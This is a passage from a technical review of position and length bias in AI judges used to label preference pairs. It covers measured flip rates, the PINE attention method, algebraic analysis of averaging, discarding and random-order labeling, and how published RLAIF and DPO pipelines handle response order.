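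Repeated sampling in one order leaves a slot preference in place, so splitting the same number of samples between both orders should work better. Wang and colleagues tested this against human verdicts on 80 questions. GPT-4's accuracy was 60.9% with six samples in one order and 62.5% with three in each order. ChatGPT's was 55.6% and 58.7%. These gaps amount to one or two questions. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* provides stronger evidence from a related task, in which the labeler picks a score from a list. With ten judgments per item, rotating the list beat repeating a fixed order in 8 of 12 comparisons and never did detectably worse. The gains were largest for the most biased labelers.

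Once a pipeline uses both orders, further repetition may not help. Lee and colleagues averaged both orders throughout, and tried sampling 16 written rationales per order instead of one. Agreement with human preferences fell from 78.0% to 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3, and to 72.8% at a temperature of 1.0. The number of samples probably did not cause the drop, because 4 samples gave almost the same results as 16. The single rationale was generated at a temperature of zero, and Lee and colleagues suspect that higher temperatures produce worse reasoning.

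### Option labels, wording and how the program reads the verdict

In most prompts the second response is also the one called "B" or "2", so a preference for the label can't be distinguished from a preference for the position. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey varied the labels in tests for the Collective Intelligence Project, a research non-profit. Eight models together chose "Response B" about 61% of the time. Replacing the letters with arbitrary names such as "ID_123" reduced the preference by 4 to 7 percentage points but often did not remove it. Small changes in phrasing or label style could shift it by 5 to 10 points. Telling the models to avoid position bias did not reliably reduce it, and with options labeled "(A)" and "(B)", the instruction increased the preference for the second option by more than 5 points.

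The labels given to the two responses can also change the flip rate. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had Qwen3-8B judge the 620 pairs in JudgeBench with three sets of labels and otherwise identical prompts. Its verdict flipped on 78% of pairs with the labels 1 and 2, 70% with A and B, and 51% with X and Y. *The Coin Flip Judge?* rewrote the whole prompt without changing its meaning, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

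Villuri and colleagues mainly study how a program reads the verdict. Comparing the probabilities of the two label tokens yields a verdict even if the model was about to write something else, such as the start of an explanation. The three Qwen3 models they tested would have written something other than a label on 12% to 49% of JudgeBench pairs. On 924 such pairs, swapping the order flipped the verdict 90% of the time when it was read from the label probabilities, compared with 48% when the model could write out its answer. In 827 of the 829 flips with label probabilities, the model chose whichever response was in slot 1 both times.

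This problem may be specific to certain models and prompts. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini almost always began their answers with a label, and Villuri and colleagues could not test closed models. Accuracy usually changed by less than a point, because the Qwen3 models were close to guessing on those pairs either way. Lee and colleagues also read label probabilities, but their prompt ends with "Preferred Summary=", which makes a bare digit the natural next token. Villuri and colleagues think a similar technique, writing the start of the model's answer for it, is a plausible remedy, but they have not tested it.

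### Reasoning before the verdict

A labeler that writes its verdict before its explanation can't use the explanation to decide. When Wang and colleagues had the labeler explain first, agreement with human verdicts rose from 52.7% to 56.5% for GPT-4 and from 44.4% to 52.6% for ChatGPT. This gain in accuracy doesn't directly show that order mattered less.

Comparisons that measure consistency have mixed results. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) compared the same models with and without a thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. Thinking made verdicts more consistent under every bias tested, including position. On Feng and colleagues' hard set, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 also flipped its verdicts less often than DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model.

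Written reasoning can also make verdicts depend more on order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compared the scores that labelers gave in the two orders. Judging without written reasoning always lowered the mean squared difference, even when it raised the mean absolute difference. Squaring gives large differences more weight, so reasoning had produced more sharply different scores between the two orders. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found something similar when four small open models chose between economic options. When the models explained themselves first, the estimated position bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 8B and reversed direction for Qwen3 8B, going from 0.31 to −1.14.

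Both sets of results make sense if reasoning helps a labeler find differences it would otherwise miss, but also commits it to whatever it has already argued. If the argument starts out favouring one slot, the final verdict becomes more confident and no less biased. The benefit should then depend on the task. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (2026) reports this pattern for question answering with text and images. Raising one model's thinking budget from 1,000 to 24,000 tokens reduced order-related changes from 41% to 28% on difficult medical questions. On an easier benchmark, the rate stayed at roughly 8% to 12% whatever the budget.

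### Causal attention and position encodings

Order can also affect what a model notices. *Tampered ML* (2026) asked models to choose between a research proposal and a copy with a planted flaw. They often picked the original in only one of the two orders, usually the same one. In the order where a capable model chose correctly, its explanation identified the planted flaw more than 86% of the time, so lucky guesses don't explain the pattern. The paper suggests that reading the flawed version affects how the model then judges the original.

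The way language models process text makes such an effect possible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, trace it to two components of the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current models. (This is a different group from the one that tested GPT-4 and ChatGPT.) A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers and updates it layer by layer. Most operations treat every token separately, so order can't affect them. The exception is attention, which mixes information from other tokens into each one:

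$$H = \left[\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{PE} K_{PE}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) \odot \mathbb{1}_{\text{causal}}\right] V$$

Each token has a query in $Q$, a key in $K$ and a value in $V$, all vectors with $d$ entries. The match between one token's query and another's key determines how much of the second token's value goes into the first token's output.

The first source of order dependence is the causal mask, which lets each token use information only from itself and earlier tokens. The model therefore represents the response in slot 1 without any information from slot 2, but uses information from slot 1 when it represents the response in slot 2. Swapping the responses changes both representations before the model reaches its verdict.

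The second source is the position encoding, marked $PE$ in the formula. The most common kind, rotary encoding, rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the strength of a match depends on the distance between tokens and tends to weaken as that distance grows. This favours recent text. In a test with 20 documents, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that causal attention generally favoured earlier text instead.

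These components explain how order can affect a verdict, but not how large the effect is in a given model or which position it favors. In the Qwen1.5 family, the 4-billion-parameter model was right on 29.5% of test pairs when the better response came first and 76.6% when it came second. The 110-billion-parameter model was right more often when the better response came first, at 87.2% compared with 75.7% when it came second. Training must therefore determine much of the bias.

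A model's internal state also helps predict whether its verdict will flip when the order is swapped. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of four labelers, recorded while each read a pair in one order. The classifiers predicted flips better than a baseline that used the verdict and other features visible from outside the model.

### Removing order from the computation

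Wang, Zhang and colleagues' method, PINE, changes attention so that the order of the responses can't affect the output. It needs no training and has two parts:

1. Tokens in each response can draw on the whole of the other response. Within a response, attention stays causal, because the order of its own words matters.
2. The model assigns new positions. While it processes a response, it treats that response as the last one. For the tokens after both responses, including the verdict, it computes attention without position encodings, averages it over the length of each response, and places the response with more attention closer.

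Neither step uses the original order, so if a layer's inputs don't depend on that order, its outputs don't either. By induction, the same holds for the whole model, so the labeler always gives the same verdict in both orders.

The group tested PINE on RewardBench, a collection of 23 datasets of response pairs in which the better answer is known. Accuracy on the full set rose by 1.4 points for Llama 3 70B and 1.9 for Llama 3 8B, but fell by 1.1 for Qwen1.5-72B. The reported gains were much larger on the reasoning subset, where Llama 3 70B rose from 78.9% to 87.6% and passed GPT-4o.

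PINE's gains on reasoning probably overstate its benefit. The baseline is ordinary inference with a random order, which should score near the average of the two fixed orders. For Llama 3 70B, the fixed orders scored 87.8% and 80.3%, an average of 84.1%, but the random-order score is lower than either. Measured against the average, PINE's gain falls from 8.7 points to 3.5 for Llama 3 70B and from 8.1 to almost nothing for Llama 3 8B. Qwen2.5-72B still gains about 6 points.

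Blocking all attention between the responses also removes the asymmetry in how the model processes them, but Llama 3 8B scored only about 56% on the reasoning subset with such methods, compared with 73.4% with PINE. The labeler evidently needs attention between the responses to compare them, and the bias arises because that attention runs in only one direction.

PINE took about twice as long as ordinary inference on judging tasks, roughly the same as labeling each pair in both orders. Both models tested scored higher with PINE than with two-order labeling, by 4.4 and 4.8 points on reasoning but by less than a point on the full set. PINE made some models worse at following the judging instructions, so that they answered the user's question instead of comparing the responses. Developers can apply it only to models whose internals they can modify, which rules out labelers available solely through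 a provider's interface. A labeler running PINE always gives the same verdict in both orders, so developers can no longer use a swap test to spot pairs that were too close to call.

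## What averaging, discarding and randomising do to the labels

Developers usually deal with position bias in one of three ways. The averaging rule labels each pair in both orders and averages the two preference probabilities or scores. The discarding rule also labels both orders, but keeps the pair only if the same response wins twice. The random-order rule labels each pair once, in an order drawn at random. An algebraic model with two numbers per pair is enough to work out what each rule does to a label. Most of what follows is derived from that model, not taken from published results.

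### Content preference and slot offset

This is the position model from *OSCAR* again, written for a response instead of a slot. Let $d$ be how strongly the labeler favours response A over response B on content, and let $b$ be its offset toward slot 1. Both are in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that 0 means an even chance and 1 means a probability of 73%. Then

$$p_1 = \sigma(d+b), \qquad p_2 = \sigma(d-b)$$

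where $p_1$ is the probability that A wins when it stands in slot 1, and $p_2$ the probability that it wins from slot 2. The model assumes that the labeler has to choose a response, that the offset is equally large whichever response comes first, and that the two verdicts are independent once $d$ and $b$ are fixed. Note that $d$ is the labeler's own preference, so a label that matches it can still be wrong.

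Davidson and Beaver added an order effect to the Bradley–Terry model in 1977. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) uses their version for chess, where the order effect is the advantage of playing white. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI judges in *DIAL*. They collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 models, presenting each comparison in both orders, and found that the fitted order effects differed between models in size and sign.

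An offset of 1 is not unusual. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) fitted offsets for 15 models, ranging from −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat to +1.74 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. At −2.40, a model shown two equally good answers would pick the second about 92% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an offset of +1.42 and GPT-5.1 had one of +0.95. The Claude figure indicates a bias toward the first answer, whereas most other measurements of Claude models have found a bias toward the second.

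### Averaging both orders

If a program can read the labeler's probabilities, it can average the two log-odds:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(d+b) + (d-b)\bigr] = d$$

Averaging the two log-odds cancels the offset exactly, and half their difference gives $b$, so a swap test with soft verdicts measures both the preference and the bias. *BayesJudge* and Cai and colleagues both prove versions of this result. With only one order, the program gets $d+b$ and cannot separate the effect of content from the bias.

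Most pipelines that average do so with probabilities, which gives a different answer. With $d = 1$ and $b = 1$, response A wins with probability $\sigma(2) = 0.881$ from slot 1 and $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ from slot 2, for an average of 0.690. Without the offset, the labeler would have given A a probability of $\sigma(1) = 0.731$. The averaged label is closer to one half than this probability, and Cai and colleagues show that this happens whenever $d$ and $b$ are both nonzero.

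Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds still always give the same winner, because the average of two probabilities exceeds one half exactly when the average of their log-odds exceeds zero. DPO therefore gets the same training pair either way. The choice does affect a reward model trained on soft labels and any filter on confidence. A filter that keeps pairs labeled above 0.7 would drop the pair in the example if the program averaged probabilities and keep it if the program averaged log-odds.

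The size of the shrinkage depends on the quality gap. In log-odds, averaging probabilities lowers the label by

$$\log\frac{1 + e^{d}\cosh b}{e^{d} + \cosh b}$$

for positive $d$, where $\cosh z = (e^z + e^{-z})/2$. This is 0.20 in the example and never exceeds $\log\cosh b$, which is 0.43 at $b = 1$. Wide gaps therefore lose little in proportion. For close pairs, *OSCAR* derives a simple factor: averaging multiplies the log-odds by about $1 - D^2$, where $D = \tanh(b/2)$ is the share of equally good pairs on which the labeler picks slot 1, minus the share on which it picks slot 2. A labeler that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has $D = 0.8$, and its averaged labels keep only 36% of the strength of its preference.

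This formula closely predicts the shrinkage measured in real labelers. *OSCAR* estimated each model's offset on 594 prompts. It then used 198 other prompts to measure how strongly the model's verdicts responded to quality, with and without a term for position. Across 15 models, the logarithms of the predicted and measured shrinkage correlated at 0.99. When Llama-4-Scout labeled both orders and the labels were averaged, the measured response to quality was 54% of its position-adjusted value.

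Uneven shrinkage also prevents any single set of reward scores from fitting the averaged labels exactly. Suppose A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, so A beats C by 2, with $b = 1$ for every pair. The averaged labels have log-odds of 0.80, 0.80 and 1.67, but scores that fit the two smaller gaps would put A ahead of C by only 1.60. Cai and colleagues prove that such a mismatch almost always arises, but note that it may be small, as it is here. For one labeler with a moderate offset, the averaged labels behave much like the true preferences on a compressed scale. Mixing labelers is more of a problem because each compresses the scale by its own factor, so the same soft label stands for different preferences depending on the labeler.

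Averaging log-odds can also go wrong, because one extreme probability can determine the label. If the labeler gives A a probability of 0.9999 in one order and 0.3 in the other, the average probability is 0.65, but the average log-odds correspond to 0.985. That higher figure is correct if the offset really is about 5, but misleading if the 0.9999 is an accident of wording or of how the program reads the verdict.

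### One call in a random order

Under the random-order rule, A is in slot 1 half the time, so the label favours A with probability $(p_1+p_2)/2$. This is the same 0.690 that averaging gives, so the two rules have the same expected label and differ only in its variability.

With soft verdicts, the random-order rule stores either 0.881 or 0.5 for the pair in the example, depending on the draw, while averaging always stores 0.690. With hard verdicts (counted as 1 for A and 0 for B), a single label under the random-order rule has a variance of 0.214, and the mean of two labels, one from each order, has a variance of 0.089. Most of that reduction comes from making two calls instead of one. The mean of two labels whose orders were each drawn at random would have a variance of 0.107, and using each order exactly once lowers that by 17%.

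In practice, the benefit of exact balance can be too small to notice. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that, for every judge and dataset, correlation with human ratings was nearly the same with ten balanced orderings of a list of scores as with ten random ones. About three random orderings gave most of the achievable gain. The arithmetic is similar for pairs of responses.

More labels reduce the variance but don't remove the shrinkage, since their average converges on 0.690, not 0.731. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, prove a related result for judges that read a batch of items in one prompt and accept or reject each one. In their data, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a research proposal 73.0% of the time if it had just rejected one and 66.6% if it had just accepted one. Shuffling the batches and averaging the verdicts still identifies the best item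 under mild conditions. But it can give a biased estimate of how much better one group of items is than another, however many batches the judge reads, because averaging probabilities is not the same as averaging quality.

### Discarding pairs that flip

With independent calls, A wins both times with probability $p_1p_2$, and B wins both times with probability $(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Dividing one by the other gives the odds that a surviving pair favours A:

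$$\frac{p_1\,p_2}{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)} = e^{d+b}\,e^{d-b} = e^{2d}$$

A kept pair therefore favours A with probability $\sigma(2d)$, and the offset has dropped out. It affects only the share of pairs that survive, which simplifies to

$$P(\text{kept}) = \frac{\cosh d}{\cosh d + \cosh b}$$

The table shows both results for a content preference of $d = 1$.

| Offset $b$ | A wins from slot 1 | A wins from slot 2 | Average of both orders | Pairs kept | Kept pairs favouring A |
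|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 60.7% | 88.1% |
| 1 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 50.0% | 88.1% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% | 29.1% | 88.1% |
| 3 | 98.2% | 11.9% | 55.1% | 13.3% | 88.1% |

The top row shows that discarding does more than remove position bias. Even when the labeler has no offset, 39% of pairs are discarded because the two verdicts disagree by chance. Among the remaining pairs, the share labelled A rises from 73.1% to 88.1%, entirely because two independent verdicts that agree are stronger evidence than one.

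By the same formula, the flip rate exceeds 50% only when the offset is larger than the content preference. Awuni and colleagues measured a flip rate of 55.4% across four open model families. If the formula holds, position mattered more than content for many of those pairs.

The offset also changes which pairs in a dataset are kept. At $b = 3$, the rule keeps 9% of pairs with $d = 0$ and 50% of pairs with $d = 3$, compared with 39% and 87% at $b = 1$. A more biased labeler leaves a smaller set with a higher proportion of easy pairs. Its kept labels can look more accurate on average than those of a less biased labeler, even though the accuracy at each value of $d$ is the same.

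### Greedy decoding and ties

The analysis above assumes that the labeler samples its verdict. With greedy decoding, the model always outputs its most probable token, so A wins from slot 1 if $d + b$ is positive and from slot 2 if $d - b$ is positive. Discarding pairs whose verdict changes with the order therefore keeps only those where the content preference is stronger than the position bias, $|d| > |b|$. Each remaining pair has the label that the content preference implies.

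The random-order rule gives the surviving pairs the same labels and every other pair a label that depends on a coin toss. If a greedy labeler changes its verdict on 30% of pairs when the order is swapped, 15% of its random-order labels contradict its own content preference. Many labelers are almost deterministic even when they sample. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini changed only 8% of its verdicts at a temperature of 1.

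Pairs below the threshold still contain information if the program can read probabilities. With $d = 0.5$ and $b = 2$, a greedy labeler picks slot 1 in both orders, so the discarding rule drops the pair. But the log-odds for A are 2.5 in one order and −1.5 in the other, and averaging these soft verdicts gives 0.5, which recovers the preference for A.

Averaging hard verdicts cannot do this, because one win for each response averages to a tie. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, taking the judge's most probable verdict in each order and then combining the two gave an accuracy of 56.7% in one test and 57.5% in another. Combining the two probability distributions first and then taking the most probable verdict gave 73.1% and 78.1%. When the mean was used instead of the most probable verdict, it made almost no difference whether the orders were combined before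 or after taking it.

A tie also needs somewhere to go in training. A reward model can fit a soft label of 0.5, which pulls the two scores together. Standard DPO has no such option, since the Bradley–Terry model behind it allows only wins and losses, and a developer who drops the ties is back to the discarding rule. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) replaces Bradley–Terry with one of two older models that reserve some probability for a tie. One of them, by Davidson, happens to describe the swap test exactly. In the version that Glickman gives, with strengths $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the three outcomes have probabilities in the ratio

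$$e^{\theta_A} \;:\; e^{\theta_B} \;:\; \nu\, e^{(\theta_A+\theta_B)/2}$$

for a win by A, a win by B and a tie. With independent calls, the swap test gives two wins for A, two wins for B and a flip in the ratio $e^{d} : e^{-d} : 2\cosh b$. The two match if $\theta_A - \theta_B = 2d$ and $\nu = 2\cosh b$. A developer could therefore keep the flips, enter them as ties in a loss of this kind, and let the tie parameter absorb the position bias.

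Such a tie does not mean that the labeler rates the responses as equal. The tie parameter grows with the offset, and even at $b = 0$ it equals 2, because an undecided labeler's choices in the two orders can disagree by chance. *BayesJudge* proves more generally that if a labeler has to pick one response, its choices fit any assumed share of true ties equally well. The prompt has to include a tie option to show which pairs the labeler rates as equal.

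### What 10,000 labeler calls buy

Discarding uses two calls per pair and then throws some pairs away, so a fair comparison gives each method the same number of calls. The table shows results for 10,000 calls on pairs with $d = 1$ and $b = 1$.

| Rule | Pairs labeled | Labels for A | Labels for B | Ties or discards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order, hard verdicts | 10,000 | 6,904 | 3,096 | 0 |
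| Both orders, flips discarded | 5,000 | 2,202 | 298 | 2,500 discarded |
| Both orders, hard verdicts averaged | 5,000 | 2,202 | 298 | 2,500 ties |
| Both orders, soft verdicts averaged, winner taken | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

The developer can have 2,500 pairs of which 88.1% favour A, or 10,000 pairs of which 69.0% do. The larger set has a surplus of 3,808 labels for A over labels for B, exactly twice the smaller set's surplus of 1,904. This ratio doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. For each pair, the probability that A wins twice minus the probability that B wins twice always equals $p_1 + p_2 - 1$, which is also the expected surplus from one call in a random order. This holds even if the two calls are correlated. Removing flips doesn't change the surplus, but calling the model twice on each pair halves the number of pairs that the same number of calls can label.

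Training on a noisy dataset with a large surplus may be less effective than training on a clean one with a smaller surplus. As a rough guide, suppose each example pushes the trained model one unit toward the response its label favours and adds some noise specific to that prompt. The pushes add up to the surplus, while the noise grows with the square root of the number of examples. The ratio of the surplus to that square root is $3{,}808/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 38$ for the random-order set and $1{,}904/\sqrt{2{,}500} = 38$ for the kept pairs. The ratios are equal here because exactly half the pairs flip. By this measure, for a fixed number of calls, discarding flipped pairs is better if the flip rate is above 50%, and labelling each pair once in a random order is better if it is below.

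Most of the stronger labelers flip on well under half of their pairs, which favours single calls when calls are the main expense. But calls often aren't the main expense, and the random-order set needs twice as many response pairs and four times as many training examples. If the number of pairs is fixed and extra calls are cheap, discarding has the better ratio at any flip rate above zero. The rough guide also gives right and wrong labels equal weight, but in DPO a wrong label can weigh several times as much as a right one once the policy has begun to learn, which also favours discarding.

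If the program can read the probabilities, averaging them (bottom row of the table) is by far the best of the four options. It labels all 5,000 pairs in line with the labeler's content preference and discards none. Under this model, a developer with access to the probabilities therefore has little reason to discard a pair merely because its hard verdicts disagree. A pair with a weak averaged preference may still be worth dropping, but that decision should depend on $d$ rather than on whether the verdict flips.

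### Preferences that follow the response

The content preference $d$ includes every effect that moves with the response when the program swaps the order. These effects include quality and may include an order-independent bias, such as a preference for longer answers. If $d = q + v$, where $q$ is the part of the preference for A due to quality and $v$ is the part due to length, then averaging log-odds recovers $q + v$, and a pair that survives discarding favours A with probability $\sigma(2q + 2v)$. No rule based on swapping separates the two terms.

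Discarding makes the length preference show more strongly in the labels. Suppose that A and B are equally good but A is longer, with $q = 0$, $v = 1$ and $b = 1$. The numbers are the same as in the earlier example, but here the preference for A comes from its length. Under the random-order rule, 69.0% of labels go to the longer response, compared with 88.1% among the pairs that survive discarding. If the shorter response is better, discarding can make the labels less accurate even as it makes them more consistent. For example, when quality favours the shorter response by 0.5 and length favours the longer one by 1, the worse response wins 60% of random-order labels and 73% of kept ones.

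Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, observed a strong preference for length after a swap test. Vicuna-7B wrote 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, and GPT-4 compared pairs of answers in both orders, with contradictory verdicts counted as draws. When the lengths differed greatly, GPT-4 almost always preferred the longer answer. They acknowledge that the longer answers may have been better, so they also compared GPT-4's choices with human labels on a dialogue dataset. GPT-4 often agreed with people who had chosen the longer response, and much less often with people who had chosen the shorter one.

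Xu and colleagues built a test in which length was unrelated to quality. They assembled each answer from a fixed number of true and false statements, then added empty elaboration to some answers at random. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborated version in every pair with equal content. For five models with this bias, the researchers tried to recover the best 5 of 30 answers from all the verdicts. Ranking by simple win counts recovered 61% of them, as did taking a majority vote over both orders. Adjusting the scores for length raised the figure to 85%. This shows that balancing the orders leaves the length preference in place. It provides little evidence about how well swapping removes position bias, because the win counts already drew on both orders.

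A better statistical model can't separate quality from length either. Xu and colleagues prove that if every response has its own unknown quality and a fixed length, shifting some of the preference from $q$ to $v$ leaves the probability of every possible verdict unchanged. The comparisons determine the sum of $q$ and $v$ and the offset $b$, but not how the sum divides between $q$ and $v$. In 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of the length coefficient fit the data equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons didn't change this. Position can be separated from quality because a program can change a response's slot without changing the response.

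Their remedy was to apply the same method to length by writing a terse and an elaborate version of each answer. When the labeler compares the two, quality cancels, leaving only the length preference and the slot offset. With this design, the data did determine the coefficient. Adjusting for length without such comparisons means assuming that length and quality are unrelated, which can do harm. On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, better summaries tend to be longer, and the adjustment lowered the share of top summaries recovered from 52% to 43%.

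### Offsets that vary from pair to pair

Using a single $b$ for each labeler is a simplification. Glickman criticises the same assumption in chess models, because stronger players may benefit more from playing white, and he lets the offset vary with the two players' average strength. His evidence for this effect is weak, because white's advantage rose only slightly at the highest ratings in 11,802 decisive games. There is stronger evidence that the offset varies for AI labelers, since GPT-5.4-mini's changed sign between reading passages and student essays.

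Averaging still cancels the offset when it varies between pairs, provided each pair's offset is the same size in both orders. The formula $\sigma(2d)$ for kept pairs also holds under that condition. Variation can cause errors in a method that needs fewer labelling calls, in which the developer estimates $b$ from a small swap-tested sample and subtracts it from single-order verdicts on the remaining pairs. Suppose the average offset is 1 and the labeler favours A, in slot 1, with log-odds of 2. Subtracting gives $d = 1$. If the offset on this pair is really 2.5, the true preference is −0.5 and the corrected label names the wrong response.

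Cai and colleagues found that this kind of correction works well for ranking models. With only 5% of comparisons repeated in the swapped order, their method remained stable on three datasets of human preferences, while a method that ignored order deteriorated badly. They also simulated offsets that varied between pairs. As the standard deviation of the offsets rose from 0 to 1, the rank correlation between estimated and true scores fell only from 0.97 to 0.93. Errors in individual offsets largely cancel in a ranking because it combines many comparisons, but they don't cancel in a training label for a single pair.

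Cai and colleagues show that an offset can sometimes be estimated without the swapped sample, from comparisons that form a loop. If the labeler compares A with B, B with C and C with A, each time with the first-named response in slot 1, the content preferences add up to zero, so the three log-odds add up to $3b$. This helps a pipeline that samples several responses to each prompt. With the usual two responses, the only loop is the swap itself.

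The assumption that averaging does need is that the offset has the same size whichever response comes first. Let it be $b_A$ when A is in slot 1 and $b_B$ when B is. The two log-odds are then $d + b_A$ and $d - b_B$, and their average is

$$d + \tfrac{1}{2}(b_A - b_B)$$

This could happen if reading a flawed answer first changes how the labeler reads the sound one, as *Tampered ML* suggests for research proposals with planted errors. A single swap test would not reveal the problem, because a model with one preference and one offset fits any pair's two log-odds perfectly, whether or not the model is true.

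### Verdicts that share an error

The formula $\sigma(2d)$ counts the second call as independent evidence, but a labeler that misunderstands a question will probably misunderstand it in both orders. Cai and colleagues allow for this by treating all of a judge's verdicts on the same pair as one cluster. In simulations where the verdicts on a pair shared a random error, their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 93% to 96% of the time. Intervals that treated every verdict as independent were too narrow, and adding verdicts made the problem worse.

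Shared errors lower the accuracy of the pairs kept after discarding. Suppose $d$ would be 1 if the labeler read every pair correctly, but misreadings raise it to 2 on half the pairs and lower it to 0 on the other half. With $b = 1$, the discarding rule keeps 55% of the pairs, and 81% of those favour A, compared with the 88% predicted by the formula with $d = 1$. The gap widens as the shared errors grow, and extra swap tests do not close it, because the labeler repeats the same mistake each time.

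## What published training pipelines do about order

When an AI labeler compares two responses, some developers average its results over both orders, and others pick one order at random. Other developers have a judge score each response alone, so neither response comes first. Developers who compare pairs usually say they want to avoid position bias but give little evidence that their method works.

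### Averaging both orders

For RLAIF, Lee and colleagues had the labeler compare every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the two probability distributions. They did so because their swap test had found position bias in all three sizes of PaLM 2. The test didn't measure how well averaging corrects that bias.

On the summarization task, the labeler used two calls for each order, one to write out its reasoning and one to give its preference. The dataset has about 92,000 comparisons, so labeling all of it takes roughly 370,000 calls, half of them for the second order.

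Averaging probabilities weakens the soft labels on which the reward model trains. Lee and colleagues' main measure of label quality couldn't detect this because it only counts how often people preferred the response with the higher probability. The reinforcement learning stage balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model, so weakening all labels equally would have an effect similar to strengthening that penalty.

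Guo and colleagues used the same prompting method inside online DPO and also averaged the scores from both orders, which they say is to avoid position bias. They tried the labels with three loss functions, DPO, IPO and SLiC, which need only a winner and a loser, so weakened probabilities do no harm. With 128 pairs per step, a run of 12,000 steps (about the length they plot) labels 1.5 million pairs, and the second order adds another 1.5 million calls. Their prompt did not ask for written reasoning, so each order needed only one call.

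### Drawing the order at random

Hugging Face's *Judges*, a 2024 documentation page for the open-source training library TRL, describes ready-made labelers with a default-on setting, `shuffle_order`, whose stated purpose is to avoid positional bias. The page includes no measurements of the bias or of how shuffling affects the labels. Two of the labelers send both responses to a language model, by default Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, and allow it one token of output. Each pair is judged once, in one order, and gets a hard verdict.

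As a result, two developers can both run online DPO and get different labels. Hugging Face's newer page, *Online DPO Trainer*, presents TRL's version of the method Guo and colleagues introduced. Guo and colleagues averaged both orders, but a TRL judge with the 2024 default labels each pair once. If that judge is deterministic, about half of the pairs whose label flips when the order is swapped would get a label that contradicts the judge's content preference.

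The newer page lists the judges among TRL's experimental features. It also reports training runs on Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, done to check that the trainer works. A reward model supplied the labels for those runs, and it scores each response separately, so the runs don't test shuffling.

A developer who writes a new TRL judge also has to program the shuffling. The 2024 page's example of a custom judge, which picks a response by its length, accepts the `shuffle_order` setting but never uses it. That is harmless when comparing lengths, but a developer who adapted the example to a language model without adding shuffling would have the model judge each pair's responses in the order they arrived.

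The calling program also has to handle failed verdicts, since the judge outputs −1 when the language model returns something other than a valid choice. This could happen often when the model may write only one token, because the Qwen3 models that Villuri and colleagues tested would often have started with something other than a label. A program that checks only whether the first response won would record each failure as a win for the second. In online DPO, this would add noise but no consistent bias, because the policy generates both responses in the same way.

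### Using a random-order verdict as a filter

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, also randomised the order of each pair, but used the verdict to filter pairs. Each pair consists of two complete records of a model answering a financial question using data tools. One is a reference record from an existing collection, and the other comes from the model being trained. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read both and either chose one or declared a tie, and the researchers kept only the pairs in which the reference won. They don't report how many pairs this removed, or test whether randomising the order made a difference.

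The reference is always the preferred response in this dataset, so position bias can't reverse a label, but it can make the filter less selective. In the tests by Xu, Zeng and colleagues described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an offset of +1.42 towards slot 1. The table shows what the same offset would do here, leaving out ties and assuming the two verdicts on a pair are independent. Its columns cover pairs where the labeler's content preference is 1 log-odds unit in either direction.

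| Filter | Kept when the labeler prefers the reference | Kept when it prefers the other record |
|---|---|---|
| One call, no position bias | 73% | 27% |
| One call in random order, offset 1.42 | 66% | 34% |
| Reference must win in both orders, offset 1.42 | 36% | 5% |

With one call per pair and the responses in random order, the filter keeps about two pairs that fit the labeler's content preference for every one that doesn't. Requiring two wins raises the ratio to about seven to one.

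### Lower weights for uncertain pairs

*TUR-DPO* (Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues, 2026) used both orders and kept the uncertain pairs, but gave them less weight in the DPO loss. People labeled the dialogue and summary pairs in its dataset of 614,000, and an AI labeler labeled the other 354,000, which cover mathematics, reasoning and factual questions. For each prompt in the AI-labeled set, a model wrote four answers and the labeler ranked them using what the paper calls "side flipping". The training pair combines the top-ranked answer with a rejected answer that is almost as likely under the reference model.

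A flip does not itself lower a pair's weight. The weight comes from a separate estimate of how uncertain the reasoning in each answer is. A program breaks the answer into claims and the links between them, and repeats this three times with small changes to the prompt or temperature. The uncertainty $u$ grows if the three versions differ or if a checking model is unsure whether the claims are correct. The weight of a pair is then

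$$w = \text{clip}\!\left(\frac{1.2}{1+\bar u},\ 0.05,\ 1\right)$$

where $\bar u$ is the average uncertainty of the two answers and the clip function keeps the result between 0.05 and 1. A pair has full weight until $\bar u$ exceeds 0.2, and half weight at 1.4. Two sound, clearly argued answers of equal quality would both have low uncertainty. The labeler could easily flip on such a pair, yet the pair would keep its full weight.

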